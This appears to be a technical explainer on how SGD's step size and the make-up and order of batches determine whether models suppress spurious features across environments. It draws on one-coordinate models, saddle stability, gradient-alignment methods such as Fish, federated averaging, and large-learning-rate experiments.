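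If the two environments strictly alternate at η = 0.05, training eventually settles into a cycle in which the spurious weight moves between about 0.27 and 0.45. The cycle lies between the invariant solution, where this weight is 0, and the associational one, where it is 1. Below the threshold, then, training passes close to the invariant solution and then moves away. Above the threshold, up to a limit discussed later, q tends to zero in the long run, so stopping early is unnecessary, at least in this model without measurement error.

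### Typical growth and mean growth

When the environments come in random order, the mean of q can grow while its typical value shrinks. The mean strength is 1, so while q is small, its mean grows by a factor of 1 + η per step, whatever the step size. At η = 0.1 and without the term ηq², the mean grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps, but a run with 50 steps in each environment ends at 13 per cent of its starting value.

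A few extreme runs account for the discrepancy. With 60 steps at strength 6 and 40 at strength −4, q grows about 2,400-fold. With 40 steps at strength 6 and 60 at strength −4, it falls to seven millionths of its starting value. About half of the mean comes from runs with at least 73 steps at strength 6, which are only about two runs in a million. Even those runs could not reach such large values in actual training, because the term ηq² stops the growth once q is large.

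The typical behaviour of q depends on the average change in its logarithm. Each step adds log(1 + ηξ) to log q, and by the law of large numbers the average of these terms approaches E[log(1 + ηξ)]. This long-run average growth rate of log q is called the Lyapunov exponent of q, and it is about +0.02 at η = 0.05 and −0.02 at η = 0.1. When it is negative, q eventually becomes and stays small in almost every run of the linear recursion, even while its mean grows without limit.

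Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, use a continuous-time version of the same calculation. For a quantity with mean growth rate μ and random fluctuations of relative size ζ, the logarithm drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2, so zero attracts the quantity when μ < ζ²/2. The running example has μ = η and ζ² = 25η² per step, which puts the threshold at 0.08, close to the exact 0.083. For a single parameter θ that SGD cannot move away from exactly zero, they derive the condition

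L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

where L is the training loss and D measures the gradient noise. The first term may be negative, so noise can hold SGD at a local maximum of the loss it is supposed to lower. In their setting D is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, and larger batches weaken the attraction. Larger single-environment batches do not have this effect on the spurious signal, since they leave the difference between the environments untouched.

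A negative exponent still allows large temporary increases. At η = 0.1, about 30% of runs of the linear recursion grow from 0.001 to 1 before decaying. At η = 0.2, only about 1% do. Starting from a smaller value also makes this growth less likely, which is why the definition of attraction that Chen and colleagues adopt requires only that SGD stay nearby with high probability if it starts close enough.

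### How the proof limits the excursions

Xu and colleagues need a bound on these excursions within the training time, and the sign of the exponent does not supply one. They follow a power q^γ with γ between 0 and 1. Such a power is a concave function, which gives less weight to the rare large values that dominate the mean. A second-order expansion gives

E[(1 + ηξ)^γ] ≈ 1 + γηE[ξ] − ½γ(1 − γ)η²Var[ξ].

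If the right-hand side is below 1, the mean of q^γ falls even though the mean of q rises. In the running example at η = 0.1, the mean of q^0.1 falls by about 0.08 per cent per step. Xu and colleagues plot the same contrast for the norm of the spurious part, whose mean rises while the mean of its 0.1 power falls.

The concave function comes from earlier work on noisy labels. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied a model that predicts Σ vⱼ²xⱼ, where an error s added to the label changes vⱼ by an amount proportional to ηs·xⱼvⱼ. This noise is also proportional to the parameter, so it fades as the parameter approaches zero. They proved that SGD with such noise and a suitable schedule of step sizes recovers a sparse signal, even from a large initialization and with far fewer examples than parameters. Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction does not, because it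 keeps pushing small parameters away from zero. The difference also appeared in an image classifier trained with large batches, where label noise improved the results by about 15 per cent and Gaussian noise by about 2. Unlike label noise, which disturbs every coordinate, switching between environments disturbs only the spurious ones.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. If it is also non-negative, the probability that it ever reaches K times its starting value is at most 1/K. So if q^γ is a supermartingale, the probability that q ever grows K-fold is at most K^(−γ). A higher γ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more variation or larger steps. The proof uses γ = 2/3, which limits the probability of a thousandfold rise to 1 per cent. In the running example, the mean of q^(2/3) starts to fall only when η exceeds about 0.22, whereas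 typical growth turns negative at 1/12. This stricter requirement explains part of the gap between the theorem's conditions and the simulations.

The full matrix problem adds a complication that the single coordinate lacks. Measurement error and the overlap between the subspaces keep feeding small amounts into the spurious part, so it cannot decay to zero. The random sequence that bounds each spurious direction from above takes this into account. Its factor is 1 + ηξ + 2η, where the extra 2η allows for the errors, and it returns to a floor whenever it would fall below that floor. The floor is

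Lₜ = max(α, 40M₁δ√(r₁ + r₂) · ρₜ),

where ρₜ is the size of the invariant part in the error-free recursion. A ceiling lies above the floor by a factor of (r₂/π)^1.5, where π is a small constant divided by M₂ log d. By the supermartingale bound, a path that leaves the floor reaches the ceiling before it returns with probability at most π/r₂. Adding up these probabilities over r₂ directions and T starting times gives at most πT, which is small because T is at most of order M₂ log d. The exponent 1.5, which also appears in the theorem's error bound, is the inverse of the power 2/3.

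The two phases of the proof then compare the growth of the invariant part with this ceiling. The floor starts at α and later rises in proportion to the invariant part, but stays a small fraction of that part. The first phase ends with all the invariant singular values between 1/4 and 7/18. In the second phase, the remaining gap for the smallest invariant singular value shrinks by at least a fraction η/4 at each step, until it is about the size of the errors, and the spurious part stays below 40M₁δ⋆.

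This argument also shows why the theorem specifies a number of training steps. Each additional starting time adds to the chance of an excursion to the ceiling, and the bound on the remainder (the part of U in neither subspace) rises by up to ηLₜ at every step. After long enough training, neither bound guarantees anything. The spurious signal may not return even then, but measurement error keeps adding to it, which gives it repeated chances to do so.

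### Saddle points without gradient noise

In the running example, the invariant solution is a saddle point of the pooled risk. The average gradient is zero there, but moving q away from zero in either direction lowers the loss, so gradient descent on pooled data would leave it after even a tiny change in q.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, classify saddle points by whether gradient noise remains at the saddle. If noise remains, it pushes SGD off the saddle. At a Type-II saddle, the noise vanishes in the escape directions, and near the saddle it can only multiply an existing displacement. The invariant solution is a Type-II saddle when each batch is large and comes from a single environment. The derivative with respect to q is proportional to q, so it is zero at q = 0 in both environments, even though the squared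 errors there are 16 and 36.

For a single direction, Ziyin and colleagues let h be the curvature of the loss on the current batch, so that each step multiplies the distance from the saddle by |1 − ηh|. They prove that the distance converges to zero in probability if and only if

E[log|1 − ηh|] < 0.

They call this probabilistic stability. Setting h = −ξ turns the condition into the negative Lyapunov exponent of the running example. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives the simpler condition

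η > −2E[h]/E[h²].

Its right-hand side is a signal-to-noise ratio, equal to the average curvature that drives SGD away divided by the strength of the fluctuations. Here the ratio is 2/26, or about 0.077, slightly below the exact threshold.

More familiar definitions of stability do not capture this effect. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the mean of the distance raised to any power of 1 or higher fails to converge to zero from almost every starting point near a saddle. This happens because the mean displacement follows ordinary gradient descent, which escapes the saddle. The proof by Xu and colleagues avoids this problem by using powers below 1. In the running example, whenever the exponent is negative, the mean of q raised to a small enough power falls.

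Ziyin and colleagues compared the two kinds of stability in a network with one hidden unit, trained on 100 data points. Its loss has a sharp minimum, a flatter minimum and a saddle at zero. A theory based on the mean squared distance predicts that, as the step size increases, SGD started at the sharp minimum moves to the flatter one and later diverges. In the experiment, SGD moved to the saddle instead, as the logarithmic condition predicted. SGD started at the flatter minimum also moved to the saddle before diverging.

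The step size can also be too large. Ziyin and colleagues map the possibilities in a model that predicts with a product uw of two parameters and sees two equally likely signal strengths, 1 and a. Setting a = −2/3 and rescaling the step size reproduces the strengths 6 and −4. Near zero, each step multiplies u + w by 1 + ηξ and u − w by 1 − ηξ, which gives the following phases in the units of the running example:

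| Step size | u + w | u − w | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/12 | grows | shrinks | learns the average spurious signal |
| 1/12 to 1/4 | shrinks | shrinks | converges to the saddle |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | shrinks | grows | learns the signal with the wrong sign |
| Above 1/3 | grows | grows | completely unstable |

They divide the first phase in two, here at η = 1/13, according to whether the mean square of u − w also shrinks. Xu and colleagues' form UUᵀ has no counterpart to u − w, so in the linear recursion suppression lasts from η = 1/12 to η = 1/3. Even within that range, large steps are risky once q is no longer near zero. At η = 0.3, if q reaches 1.8, a step at strength 6 followed by one at strength −4 takes it to about −11, and training diverges.

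Ziyin and colleagues treat convergence to the saddle mainly as a failure to learn, since the signal in their model is what should be learned. In the multi-environment problem, the same collapse is desirable because it affects only the spurious part.

With several spurious directions, the factors become matrices, and the exponent is the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of the norm of their product. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem that connects this exponent to the full nonlinear algorithm. Under regularity conditions, a solution with zero training loss is locally stable under SGD if its exponent is negative, and not locally stable if its exponent is positive. The theorem does not apply directly to the invariant solution, which has a positive loss, although large-batch updates do not move that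 solution either. Chemnitz and colleagues also caution that the exponent is difficult to use for a concrete network beyond the neighbourhood of one solution.

The logarithmic criterion also covers unbounded noise. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) applies it to gradient descent with persistent Gaussian noise in the targets. Individual steps are then not guaranteed to bring the parameters closer to a stable set, but the exponent still determines whether they approach it in the long run. The effect in that model depends on prediction errors that persist. Switching between environments also makes errors persist, because no fixed predictor fits both.

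It is less clear how strong gradient noise is in ordinary training. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) modelled SGD in networks without nonlinear units, where training moves from one saddle to the next as it learns successive features. They found that the noise does not fundamentally alter this progression. Their result is compatible with the threshold if the noise is weak enough to slow a feature's growth without reversing it. In the running example, by contrast, the standard deviation of the spurious strength is five times its mean, so attraction to saddles there is poor evidence that the sampling noise of a typical training run would suppress a feature.

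### Does the order have to be random?

The one-coordinate model also bears on the conjecture by Xu and colleagues that stochasticity is as indispensable as heterogeneity. Multiplication does not depend on order, so n steps in each environment multiply a small q by

[(1 − 4η)(1 + 6η)]ⁿ

in whatever sequence they come. Random switching has the same long-run growth rate, because each environment takes up about half of the steps. Strict alternation has the same threshold of 1/12 and involves no randomness at all.

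Alternating between environments is safer here than visiting them in random order, which allows the excursions described above. If q starts at 0.001 and η = 0.1, alternation keeps q from rising above 0.0016 and shrinks it by 4 per cent with every pair of steps. The alternation has to be fairly quick, however, because fifteen consecutive steps at strength 6 would lift q from 0.001 to nearly 1, where the term ηq² is no longer negligible and the product above no longer applies.

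Whether this contradicts the conjecture depends on what stochasticity means. If it means using separate environments in separate steps, the model supports the conjecture, since a pooled gradient multiplies p and q by the same 1 + η. If the order must also be random, alternation is a counterexample, at least with one spurious direction and no measurement error. The proof by Xu and colleagues uses random draws because its supermartingale argument requires a bound on the expected factor at each step given the past. A proof for a fixed rotation would instead bound the product of the factors over a whole cycle.

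*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) makes a similar distinction between the choice of batches and their order. Once the batches are fixed, any particular order makes SGD deviate from full-batch gradient descent. Averaged over all orders, that deviation can be written as the gradient of a penalty. A fixed order can therefore produce the effect too, but random order makes it simpler to describe.

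Order may matter more when there are several spurious directions and the environments mix them. The update matrices may not commute then, so two sequences with the same number of steps in each environment can give different products. The theorem's diagonal-dominance assumption keeps this mixing very small, so neither the theorem nor the one-coordinate model shows whether randomness would help or hurt when the mixing is larger.

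## How does the make-up and order of batches change what is learned?

In the one-coordinate model, the order of the steps matters little as long as each step uses one environment. A result about SGD that applies to any smooth model helps explain why the make-up of the batches has such an effect. In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) studied training that divides the data into n fixed batches and uses each batch once per epoch (one pass through the data).

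### A penalty on disagreement between batches

If the step size is small but not negligible, SGD does not quite follow the training loss L. Smith and colleagues proved that the parameters after one epoch, averaged over all orders of the batches, stay close to the path that infinitesimal gradient steps would take on a modified loss:

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4n) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ(θ)‖²,

where Lₖ is the loss on batch k. The extra term is η/4 times the mean squared norm of the batch gradients. Since the deviations of the batch gradients from their mean add up to zero, the term splits into two parts:

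(η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4n) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖².

The first part also appears in gradient descent on the full data, and it penalises regions where the loss is steep. The second part is the variance of the gradient between batches. When each batch comes from a single environment, this variance includes the differences between the environments' gradients. Such batches therefore roughly penalise parameters at which those gradients differ.

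In the running example, the update of q is a gradient step on the loss ¼(ξ − q²)². Near q = 0, the average of this loss is a constant minus ½E[ξ]q², which pulls q away from zero. The gradient on a single batch is about −ξq, so the penalty is ¼ηE[ξ²]q². The penalty overturns the pull when

η > 2E[ξ]/E[ξ²] = 2/26, or about 0.077.

This is again the signal-to-noise condition of Ziyin and colleagues, and it is close to the exact threshold of 0.083. Of the 26 in the denominator, 25 comes from the variance between environments and 1 from the full gradient, so nearly all of the penalty is on disagreement between environments. The two environments have identical gradients for the invariant part p, so its variance is zero.

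Below the threshold, the modified loss also predicts where training ends up. Its minimum has a spurious weight of 0.88 at η = 0.01 and 0.38 at η = 0.05, compared with 1 for the original loss. At the larger step size, strict alternation settles into a cycle in which the weight moves between 0.27 and 0.45, a range that includes the predicted 0.38.

The effect depends on the form of the model. Suppose the running example used a spurious weight b instead of q². With the loss ½(ξ − b)², the gradients in the two environments would be b + 4 and b − 6. They differ by 10 whatever b is, so the variance penalty would be constant and the minimum would stay at the associational value b = 1. With q², the difference between the gradients is proportional to q, so it disappears when q is zero.

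In the linear regression for the two hospitals, the penalty on gradient disagreement is even smaller at the wrong predictor. At the severity-only predictor, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the bill's coefficient is −20 in the first hospital and −40 in the second, so raising the coefficient would reduce the error in both, but at different rates. At the associational predictor, the derivatives are only about +0.6 and −0.6. Penalising gradient disagreement therefore does not always penalise the use of spurious features. Invariant risk minimisation avoids this problem because it differentiates with respect to a factor that multiplies the whole prediction, so a feature with a coefficient of zero adds nothing to the penalty.

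The derivation by Smith and colleagues neglects terms of order (nη)³, so it requires the step size times the number of batches per epoch to be small. They call this an extreme approximation because an epoch usually contains many batches. The running example has only two batches per epoch, but strengths of −4 and 6 amplify the step, which accounts for the gap between 0.077 and 0.083.

The result also concerns the mean over batch orders, and it requires each batch to be used exactly once per epoch. With the random draws that Xu and colleagues use, the mean of q grows at every step size, so the modified loss describes the typical run better than it describes the mean. The penalty does not depend on random order, however. Smith and colleagues show that going through the batches once forwards and once backwards gives the same second-order correction as averaging over all orders.

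### Mixing environments within a batch

Between single-environment batches and fully pooled ones lies a range of partial mixtures. Suppose that each batch combines equal amounts of data from b independently drawn environments. The spurious strength that drives the step is then the average of b draws of ξ. Its mean is still 1, but its variance falls from 25 to 25/b, and the threshold from the modified loss rises to

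2/(1 + 25/b) = 2b/(b + 25).

The exact condition, that the average of log|1 + ηξ| be negative with the averaged strength in place of ξ, gives a narrower range of useful step sizes as b increases:

| Draws per batch | Threshold from the modified loss | Step sizes up to 1/3 that suppress the spurious signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.083 to 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.151 to 0.302 |
| 4 | 0.276 | 0.235 to 0.263 |
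| 8 | 0.485 | practically none |

The range shrinks from both ends. With four draws per batch, the remaining range depends on rare batches in which all four draws have strength −4. The factor 1 − 4η is then close to zero, so a single such batch reduces q to nearly zero. This is specific to an example with only two possible strengths, so with as few as four draws per batch, little of the effect is likely to carry over to other problems. The modified loss does not capture this narrow range because its expansion becomes inaccurate for large steps.

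In ordinary pooled training, each example's environment is drawn separately, so averaging over a batch divides the variance of the spurious strength by the batch size. With the pooled batches of 5,600 measurements that Xu and colleagues used, a variance of 25 would fall to about 0.004. If every batch instead contains equal numbers of examples from both environments, the average strength is exactly 1 each time, so it doesn't vary between batches even when each has only two examples.

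Small pooled batches are also noisy, but in a simulation by Xu and colleagues, training with pooled batches of 80 measurements ended far from both the invariant and the associational solution. The simulation had 30 dimensions, with five invariant and five spurious directions, and spurious strengths of 4.5 and −3.5. Xu and colleagues take the result as a sign that training is unstable in this regime.

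A rough calculation suggests two reasons for the failure. First, mixing 80 draws reduces the standard deviation of the average spurious strength from 4 to about 0.45, which removes most of the useful disagreement between environments. Second, 80 measurements are too few to determine the matrix. Early in training, the sampling error in the strength along any direction has a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the invariant signal. Unlike disagreement between environments, this error also disturbs the invariant directions.

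### Steps across environments and steps within one

The effect of separate batches can also be described through the inner product of their gradients. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two batches at the current parameters, and H₂ the matrix of second derivatives of the second batch's loss. After a step on the first batch, the gradient on the second has changed to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, so the two steps together move the parameters by

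−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

The last term, averaged over the two possible orders, equals ½η²∇(g₁·g₂). So two successive steps, compared with one step on both batches at once, push the parameters toward places where the two gradients are better aligned. The penalty on batch gradients describes the same effect, but relative to infinitesimal steps instead of a single large one. In the running example, the inner product of the two environments' gradients with respect to q is −4 × 6 × q² = −24q² near zero, so raising it shrinks q. For p, the inner product is p², so raising it makes p grow.

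In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) turned this into a training method. Their objective subtracts a multiple of the average inner product between different environments' gradients from the training loss, but optimising it requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Fish, their algorithm that needs less computation, starts each round with a copy of the model and takes one step on a batch from each environment, in random order. It then moves the original parameters part of the way toward the copy. Moving them all the way would be plain SGD with single-environment batches. Shi and colleagues proved that, for small inner steps, subtracting the pooled-gradient component from the average Fish update leaves a part that points in the direction that increases the inner products.

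Fish was tested on images of squares and ovals. Each training environment has two colours of its own, one for each shape, so colour predicts shape perfectly within an environment. In the test images, colour is unrelated to shape. With 10 training environments, Fish classified 100 per cent of the test images correctly, while ordinary training on the average loss classified 50 per cent correctly, no better than guessing.

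Reptile, an earlier algorithm for learning to adapt quickly to new tasks, has the same inner and outer steps, but all inner steps of a round use the same environment. Its test accuracy stayed at 50 per cent for every number of environments from 5 to 50. Reptile increases the inner products between gradients from the same environment. Colour predicts shape in every batch from that environment, so aligning these gradients does nothing to discourage the use of colour. Aligning gradients from different environments does discourage it, because learning about one pair of colours doesn't help with the next pair, while learning about shape helps in every environment.

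The running example shows the same contrast. Starting from small values of p and q, take two steps in one of three ways:

| Schedule | Factor for q | q at η = 0.1 | p at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step in each environment, in turn | 1 + 2η − 24η² | 0.96 | 1.21 |
| Two steps on pooled data | 1 + 2η + η² | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Two steps within each environment from the same start, then average the results | 1 + 2η + 26η² | 1.46 | 1.21 |

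All three schedules have the same effect on the invariant part. Steps across environments shrink the spurious part, while steps within an environment make it grow faster than pooled training does. Reptile resembles the last schedule when its outer steps are small, because the updates from many rounds then average out.

Shi and colleagues also ran Fish with randomly grouped batches, which keeps the inner and outer steps but mixes the environments in each batch. Accuracy with 10 environments fell back to 50 per cent, so the algorithm's two-level structure did not produce the gain by itself.

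In the colour task, a large enough model can fit every training environment perfectly by memorising which shape goes with each colour. All the gradients are then zero and no disagreement is left, whereas in the running example the disagreement never ends. Smith and colleagues point out that when a model can fit all the training data, the original and modified losses have the same global minima. Fish's advantage on this task must therefore come from the path that training takes. More environments also helped ordinary training, which reached about 95 per cent once there were 40 or more, perhaps because memorising so many colours becomes harder than recognising two shapes.

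On more realistic data, the grouping made much less difference:

| Dataset | Fish | Fish with random grouping | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, worst region | 34.3 | 33.4 | 31.7 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.6 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 85.5 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 68.6 | 66.5 | 66.5 |

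Fish averaged 67.1 per cent test accuracy over the seven datasets of DomainBed, a standard collection of tests on new environments, against 67.0 for ordinary training. Its results varied more on another collection, WILDS. Fish raised accuracy on the group of online comments with the lowest accuracy from 56.0 to 72.8 per cent, but reached only 22.0 per cent, against 31.0 for ordinary training, on wildlife photographs from hundreds of camera locations. For several of these datasets, Fish started from a model already trained in the ordinary way, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the batches. The experiments show that the choice of batches can decide the outcome when a clean spurious cue changes completely between environments, but they give little reason to expect large gains elsewhere.

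### Federated averaging keeps the directions that vary

Federated averaging (FedAvg), the most common algorithm for federated learning, follows the third schedule in the table of factors. A server sends the current model to several clients, each client takes τ gradient steps on its own data, and the server averages the results. With τ = 1, this equals one step on the pooled loss.

Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *FedAvg with Fine Tuning*, asked what the extra local steps change. In their model, client i has outcomes

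y = ⟨B⋆wᵢ, x⟩ + noise,

where B⋆ is a d × k matrix with perpendicular columns of unit length and k is much smaller than d. All clients share the k-dimensional subspace that B⋆ spans, but each has its own coefficients wᵢ, called its head. The fitted model has the same form, with a single matrix B and a single head w. The aim is to recover the shared subspace, so that a new client has only k coefficients left to learn.

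Collins and colleagues proved that FedAvg recovers the subspace when τ is at least 2. The largest angle between the fitted and the true subspace shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The theorem assumes that clients compute exact gradients, as if they had unlimited data, and that the step size is small. It also requires a suitable starting point and enough clients in each round. The heads must vary between clients in all k directions, and the guaranteed convergence is faster when they vary more evenly.

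A single local step is not enough. If B and w are the current values, the pooled update changes B to

B(I − ηwwᵀ) + ηB⋆w̄wᵀ,

where w̄ is the average of the clients' heads. The individual heads have dropped out, and each update can improve B in only one direction. Collins and colleagues proved that for any collection of heads and any number of rounds, there is a true subspace that this procedure fails to recover, even from a start fairly close to it. The remaining distance is at least 70 per cent of the initial distance.

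With two local steps, the first moves each client's copy of w toward the client's own head. The second then changes B by an amount that depends on the product of that head with itself. These products do not cancel in the average, even when two clients have heads of opposite sign. In a simulation with 40 clients, d = 100 and k = 5, two local steps recovered the subspace, but one did not. Only the one-step procedure converged to a stationary point of the average loss, but FedAvg had the smaller error after fine-tuning on a new client.

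This result resembles the theorem of Xu and colleagues in that separate gradients show a low-rank structure that their average does not, but the two structures are nearly opposite. In the model of Collins and colleagues, a direction whose coefficient is −4 for one client and 6 for another belongs to the shared representation, and this variation helps FedAvg find it. In matrix sensing, such a direction is the spurious signal, and SGD removes it because its coefficient varies.

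The schedules account for the difference. Taking successive steps in different environments multiplies their factors, and the opposite pulls leave a negative term, which is −24η² in the running example. Taking several steps within each environment and then averaging adds the squares of the pulls' strengths, so pulls of either sign contribute to growth.

For this reason, the theorem of Xu and colleagues probably does not explain federated learning with the standard algorithm when many clients take part in each round. Averaging their results brings back the varying directions. If the server used only one client per round, it would have nothing to average, and training would again consist of successive steps in different environments.

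Which behaviour is preferable depends on whether a new hospital can fine-tune the model. If it has labelled records, it can do so, and it benefits from a representation that includes every direction that matters in at least one hospital. A hospital that must use the model as it stands cannot correct a coefficient that is wrong for its patients.

### When unmixed batches prevent learning

Separating the data into different batches can also do harm. In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on arithmetic problems. The models learned better when a small random subset of the examples came up much more often than the rest. Each batch of 64 normally mixed these repeated examples with others, but in a further experiment, each batch contained only examples from one of the two sets.

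In one task, models had to find the greatest common divisor of two integers up to a million, and were scored by how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 they predicted correctly. They scored 62 to 69 with mixed batches but never above 15 with unmixed ones, which is worse than the 27 from ordinary training without a repeated subset. The other task was multiplication modulo 67. Average accuracy was at least 67 per cent with mixed batches but about 4 per cent with unmixed ones, close to the accuracy of always giving the same answer.

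Charton and Kempe chose the repeated examples at random, so the relation between problem and answer is the same in both sets. The sets are therefore not environments in the relevant sense, and there is no spurious signal to remove. The experiment does not contradict the recovery theorem, but it is evidence against any general rule that unmixed batches improve what a model learns. Charton and Kempe did not establish why mixing is necessary. Batches of familiar and unfamiliar examples may pull the parameters in different directions, so that switching between them suppresses useful learning that a mixed batch would allow.

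Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the degree of mixing directly in *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios*. They trained image classifiers on three of the four styles in PACS and tested them on the fourth. They divided the training data into nine parts by style and group of classes, then varied how many parts went into each inner step of an algorithm similar to Fish, while keeping the total amount of data per round the same.

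| Parts in each step | Steps per round | Pairs of parts in different steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 88.60% |
| 5 and 4 | 2 | 20 | 90.31% |
| 3, 3 and 3 | 3 | 27 | 91.10% |
| 1 in each | 9 | 36 | 86.56% |

Accuracy was highest with partial mixing and lowest with complete separation. The third column gives the number of pairs of parts whose gradients the algorithm can align, which it can do only for parts in different steps. With three steps, this is already 27 of the 36 possible pairs, so further separation adds little alignment. Wang and colleagues argue that the alignment holds for every order of the steps, not just on average, but the two-step calculation does not support this. For a single order, the extra term is η²H₂g₁, which need not point in the direction that increases g₁·g₂.

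They attribute the drop at nine steps to batch normalisation, a common network layer that rescales features by their mean and spread within the batch. When a batch contains only a few classes, this rescaling removes some of what distinguishes them from the other classes. Separating the styles alone might not cause this problem. The experiment shows that a network's other components can make complete separation harmful even when the alignment itself is helpful. It does not show how much mixing of environments is best, because the nine parts differ in class as well as style.

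## Do larger steps and smaller batches reduce reliance on spurious features in neural networks?

Larger steps and smaller batches can make a neural network rely less on spurious features, even when its batches do not correspond to environments. Most networks train on such batches because their data is shuffled. In experiments on this effect, the spurious feature is usually a shortcut, meaning an easily learned feature that agrees with the label in most training examples and contradicts it in a minority. A feature that is harder to learn, called the core feature, determines the label in every example.

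A network that relies on the core feature alone can therefore fit all the training data, unlike the invariant predictor in the running example.

Two measures show how much a network relies on a shortcut. One is accuracy on an unbiased test set, where the shortcut and the label are unrelated. The other is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among groups of examples that share a label and a shortcut value, such as water birds photographed on land.

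### Experiments with the step size

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the step size on eight datasets with known shortcuts. In Colored MNIST, the shape of a handwritten digit determines the label, and the shortcut is its colour. In Double MNIST, the dimmer of two adjacent digits determines the label, and the shortcut is the brighter one. In MNIST-CIFAR, a photograph determines the label, and the shortcut is the digit paired with it. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the shortcut is the kind of distortion applied to a photograph. The parity task asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and the shortcut is the parity of a shorter string.

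The shortcut contradicts the label in 2.5 per cent of the training examples in Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and in 10 per cent in the other three datasets. Barsbey and colleagues raised this share to 25 per cent for fully connected networks on the two photograph datasets. Most runs used SGD with a constant step size, batches of 100 and no penalty on the weights, and continued until the network classified every training example correctly. Each sweep stopped where training diverged or test accuracy collapsed.

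| Dataset | Network | Step sizes | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55.3 | 85.7 |
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 85.4 | 95.6 |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
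| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2 | 47.8 |
| CelebA (portraits), worst group | Swin Transformer | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | 40.9 | 48.2 |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional image networks with 18 and 50 layers, and the Swin Transformer is a transformer for images. The accuracies are the lowest and highest in each sweep, not necessarily those at the smallest and largest step sizes, but accuracy generally rose with step size. The gain was smallest for the fully connected network on Colored MNIST. It was also modest on the portraits, where training was closer to normal practice because the network was pretrained on another dataset and fine-tuned with a more elaborate optimiser than SGD. A step size of 0.001 is very small for plain SGD on a ResNet, so some of the larger gains may come from avoiding a poor setting that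 few practitioners would use.

Other settings had similar effects. Barsbey and colleagues varied seven of them in turn for ResNet-18 and recorded these best accuracies on unbiased tests:

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 92.2 | 47.5 | 96.4 |
| Batch size | 90.3 | 46.2 | 96.6 |
| Momentum | 91.2 | 46.4 | 95.7 |
| Penalty on absolute weights (L1) | 90.3 | 46.1 | 95.9 |
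| Penalty on squared weights (L2) | 89.7 | 47.1 | 97.1 |
| Focal loss (more weight on hard examples) | 91.8 | 40.4 | 95.9 |
| Search for flat minima (ASAM) | 91.0 | 34.1 | 95.8 |
| L2 penalty with a large step size | 94.3 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Judged by accuracy alone, a large step size is one good choice among several. Barsbey and colleagues favour it because it did well on all three datasets and produced networks that kept more of their accuracy when some units were removed. Their similar results for momentum are unsurprising, because momentum adds a share μ of the previous update to each new one, which multiplies the effective step size by about 1/(1 − μ). Raising μ from 0.1 to 0.99, as they did, therefore increases the effective step size roughly 90-fold. The optimiser also matters. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, gave better worst-group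 accuracy than SGD on four benchmarks.

The benefit of large steps arises early in training. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Barsbey and colleagues started with a step size of 0.1 and later cut it to 0.001. If the cut came after about 1,000 steps, the network did almost as well as one trained with large steps throughout.

Large steps also improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has no planted shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that this is partly because large steps discourage reliance on shortcuts that nobody has identified. They estimated how much each pixel contributed to a prediction and found that networks trained with large steps depended more on the outlines of objects, and less on backgrounds and textures, than networks trained with small steps. They found the same tendency on the much larger ImageNet. These results fit their suggestion,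 but large steps might improve accuracy for another reason and make networks rely more on outlines as a by-product.

### How confident errors can undo a shortcut

Barsbey and colleagues explain the effect in four steps:

1. The network learns the shortcut first, because it is easier than the core feature. It then classifies most examples correctly and the contradicting ones wrongly.
2. Large steps make the weights grow quickly, which inflates the network's outputs. Its predictions become more confident, including the wrong ones.
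3. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, confident errors are expensive and confident correct predictions cost almost nothing. The contradicting examples come to dominate the gradient.
4. The resulting large updates disrupt the parts of the network that use the shortcut, and the core feature takes over.

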